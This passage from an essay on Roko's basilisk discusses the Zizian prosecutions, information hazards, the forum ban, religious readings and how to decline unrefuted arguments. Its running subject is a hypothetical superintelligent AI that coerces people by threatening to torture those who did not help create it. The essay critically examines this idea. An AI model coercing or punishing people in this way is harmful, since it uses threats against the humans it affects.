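LaSota faces a federal charge in Maryland of illegally possessing guns and ammunition. Moise (2026) reports in *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare* that she has pleaded not guilty, could receive up to 15 years if a jury convicts her, and faces no charge over any of the deaths. In November, Fenton (2026) reported in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* that she would represent herself.

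None of these reports lists fear of a future AI as an alleged motive for any of the killings. Prosecutors say the landlord was killed because he was about to testify against members of the group. In Pennsylvania, the prosecutor spoke of a rift between Zajko and her parents. Convictions would not settle what part, if any, the basilisk played. The people involved shared many unusual beliefs, some were living in box trucks when police arrested them, and they had long-running quarrels with people around them, so we can't single out one belief as the cause. In the 2016 survey alone, 75 people said Roko's argument was correct, which also counts against a simple link between believing it and violence.

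### Information hazards and the effect of the ban

There is a case for not spreading an idea that frightens some of the people who hear it. In his 2011 paper on information hazards, Bostrom sorted them by how they do harm. Some information tells people how to do something destructive, such as make a weapon. Some upsets whoever learns it. Some gives other people a reason to harm whoever knows it, as when a witness can identify a murderer. Bostrom also warned that drawing attention to an idea can be harmful even if anyone could already have found it.

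If Roko were right, the basilisk would endanger people the way knowledge of a crime can endanger a witness, because the AI would target them for what they knew. But Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information. If the argument fails, knowing about it doesn't make anyone a target, and the remaining harm is distress, which is real but calls for different precautions. A moderator would have to keep a sound version of the argument from readers altogether to protect them, but if the argument is unsound, he might do better to explain what is wrong with it so that they aren't needlessly afraid.

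Yudkowsky had both kinds of harm in mind in 2010, and he applied the stricter precaution. In the 2014 statement reproduced in the moderator's post, he says that experts should never discuss such hazards, even to explain why a particular proposal doesn't work, in case somebody sees how to repair it. This is sensible advice for a proposed bioweapon, but if experts follow it for a frightening argument, nobody can check their reasons for calling the argument harmless. Readers who are told that there are further objections they can't see have to take them on trust, and an anxious reader may find that hard.

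The ban very probably spread the idea. Roko's post was on the forum for only a few hours, and most of what made it famous came years later, including the *Slate* article, the *xkcd* joke and a song by Grimes. Much of the early press coverage was about the ban as well as the argument. People often call this the Streisand effect, after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous. The ban also made it hard for forum users to say publicly that they rejected the argument, so outsiders pieced the story together from rumours and screenshots.

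We can't be sure how much of this the ban caused, because the story has a monster, a secret and a curse, and might have spread without it. We also can't conclude that suppressing ideas always backfires. Hardly anyone hears about it when a moderator deletes something and it works, so the cases we know about are mostly failures.

Keeping quiet about the basilisk now protects very few people, because the idea is widely known and anyone can find it in an encyclopedia. It also leaves those who do find it with fewer good answers. Explaining the argument to somebody who asks is still different from sending it to somebody prone to obsessive fears.

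### A religious argument in secular dress?

The anthropologist Beth Singler's paper *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* treats the basilisk as an example of implicit religion, meaning commitments that take a religious form among people who don't think of themselves as religious. She traces how the argument draws on older religious ones and points to the expectation that the singularity will be a being with a will of its own. She finds these religious elements significant because they appeared in a community that aims to perfect human rationality and sees that aim as opposed to religion.

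The basilisk resembles religious doctrine in having a judge who knows what everyone did, a sin of omission and a hell, and in sparing people who have never heard the message. The resemblance doesn't refute the argument, since an argument can resemble a religious one and still be sound, and engineers are trying to build a superintelligence. The resemblance also doesn't show that the community as a whole had acquired a faith, because most members rejected the argument.

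Singler's reading is more useful for explaining why this scenario, out of countless imaginable ones, caught people's attention. Readers in societies shaped by Christianity already know a story in which a powerful being punishes those who failed to serve it. An AI that punishes people for donating on a Tuesday fits no such story, and people don't fear it. If the basilisk seems more plausible than its rivals partly because its story is familiar, then the impression is weaker evidence that it really is more plausible. Religious communities have also long known a condition they call scrupulosity, a tormenting fear of having sinned that no reassurance removes. It sounds very similar to the distress of the users the moderator describes.

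Defector's essay appeared after two Anthropic engineers had warned publicly that AI might kill everyone. One of them had resigned, but according to the essay, nearly everyone else in the industry who says such things keeps building AI. It argues that these people want the public to accept AI as inevitable, so that we stop asking whether to build it and ask only how. In the essay's view, the basilisk relies on the same trick. It projects a fixed idea of what people are like into the future, and we are then supposed to react to that future as if it had already happened.

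This criticism is fair to many versions of the argument. Anyone who reasons about how to placate the AI has stopped considering whether people could decline to build it, and in the purely social version, the only reason to build it is the belief that others will. An idea that makes people feel powerless does further harm if it discourages them from doing something that would reduce the danger. But the criticism doesn't apply to Roko, who offered his argument as a reason *not* to build such an AI. *Defector* also calls the engineers' fears laughable when applied to the AI products now on sale, but the engineers were talking about what might happen over the next ten years.

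It also doesn't follow that everyone who warns about AI has the motive the essay describes. A person can think a technology is dangerous, doubt that she can stop it alone, and work on making it safer. She may be wrong, but she is judging what other companies and governments will do, and she could change her mind if they agreed to stop developing it.

### Declining to act on an argument you can't refute

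Most people who hear the argument for complying refuse to act on it long before they can say which premise is wrong. Few people have time to study decision theory, so it would help if refusing at that point were reasonable.

In a 2013 essay, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defends a similar attitude, which he calls "epistemic learned helplessness". He had read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rearranged ancient history to fit his theories about cosmic catastrophes, and found him convincing. He then found the rebuttals convincing too, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that a skilled enough writer could persuade him of almost anything in a field he knew little about. Being persuaded was therefore no evidence that the writer was right, and he was better off keeping his earlier beliefs.

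Suppose you give a strange conclusion a 1 in 10,000 chance of being true. You have a 90 percent chance of meeting an argument for it that you can't answer if it is true, and a 30 percent chance if it is false, because clever people also defend false conclusions. Meeting such an argument multiplies the odds by 90/30, or 3, so the chance that the conclusion is true rises only to about 3 in 10,000. If you are just as likely to meet such an argument when the conclusion is false as when it is true, the chance doesn't rise at all.

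For most strange claims, it is enough to say "I can't refute this, but it's probably wrong." You can go on believing the standard history of Egypt. But that reply concedes too much to the basilisk argument, which doesn't require you to think the threat is likely. With the usual stakes, it requires only a *d* above one in a trillion, and 3 in 10,000 is 300 million times that.

Alexander's point is more useful when applied to *d*. A skilled writer could also make a convincing case for an AI that punishes people who give in to threats, or who recklessly speed up AI development. If you would find that case just as hard to answer, then your failure to answer the argument for Roko's punisher shows only that you, like everyone else, are easy to persuade about superintelligences because nobody has seen one. It doesn't show that complying is safer than refusing.

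Yudkowsky defends a different kind of refusal in his 2008 essay *Ethical Injunctions*. He thinks you should not do certain things, such as murdering an innocent person who has helped you, even if you seem to have found an excellent reason. His argument is that you are far more likely to have made a mistake than to have found the rare case in which murder is right. Suppose that one situation in a million is an exception, and that people wrongly believe they have found an exception in one situation in a thousand. Then only about one in a thousand of the people who believe they have found an exception are right.

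An injunction of this kind rules out the worst ways of complying with the threat. It is terrible to help build something you expect to torture people, or to threaten others to make them help. But the injunction doesn't obviously rule out giving $1,000 to a charity, which harms nobody.

The injunction also has to be a firm rule. If you recalculate each time, a defender can point out that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right is enough when the stakes are high enough. To follow the rule, you must keep to it even when you calculate that breaking it would be better, which means giving up on maximising expected utility case by case. Anyone who does this takes a side in the unresolved dispute about fanaticism, though nearly everyone takes that side in practice.

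The obvious objection to both proposals is that they would also have blocked good arguments. In the 1780s, when England hanged people for sex between men, Jeremy Bentham argued that it harmed nobody and that the state should not punish it. He never published the essay, and most of his contemporaries would have been sure he was wrong even if they couldn't say why. In 1847, the physician Ignaz Semmelweis told doctors in Vienna that they were carrying a fatal disease to mothers on their hands, and many of his colleagues rejected the idea. Concern about AI once seemed just as eccentric. Alexander acknowledges this problem and is glad that some people never learn the helplessness he describes, because only they can discover that something everybody takes for granted is false.

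These cases also sounded strange, but they differ from the basilisk in more important ways. Semmelweis asked doctors to wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and within about two months the death rate in his clinic fell from roughly 18 percent to 2 percent. If he had been wrong, the doctors would have lost a little time and had sore hands. Bentham's conclusion could not be tested quickly, but acting on it meant the state would stop killing people, so the risk was low compared with the harm of ignoring it. Complying with the basilisk would require a great deal, we would have no way to find out whether it helped, and rival threats would require the opposite.

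It is reasonable to demand a stronger argument when acting on a mistaken one would do serious or irreversible harm, and when later events could not reveal the mistake. This standard will sometimes lead people to reject a sound argument. Early work on the dangers of AI offered little quick feedback, so someone who applied the standard strictly in 2000 might have decided not to support it. But she could have supported a few researchers at modest expense while they looked for evidence, and changed her mind as it came in.

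A person can also take an argument seriously without acting on it. If she can't refute the basilisk, she can ask people who know more, or study it for an afternoon and then stop. She can also leave it unresolved for years. She has no better reason to expect the AI to punish her for delaying than for acting in haste.
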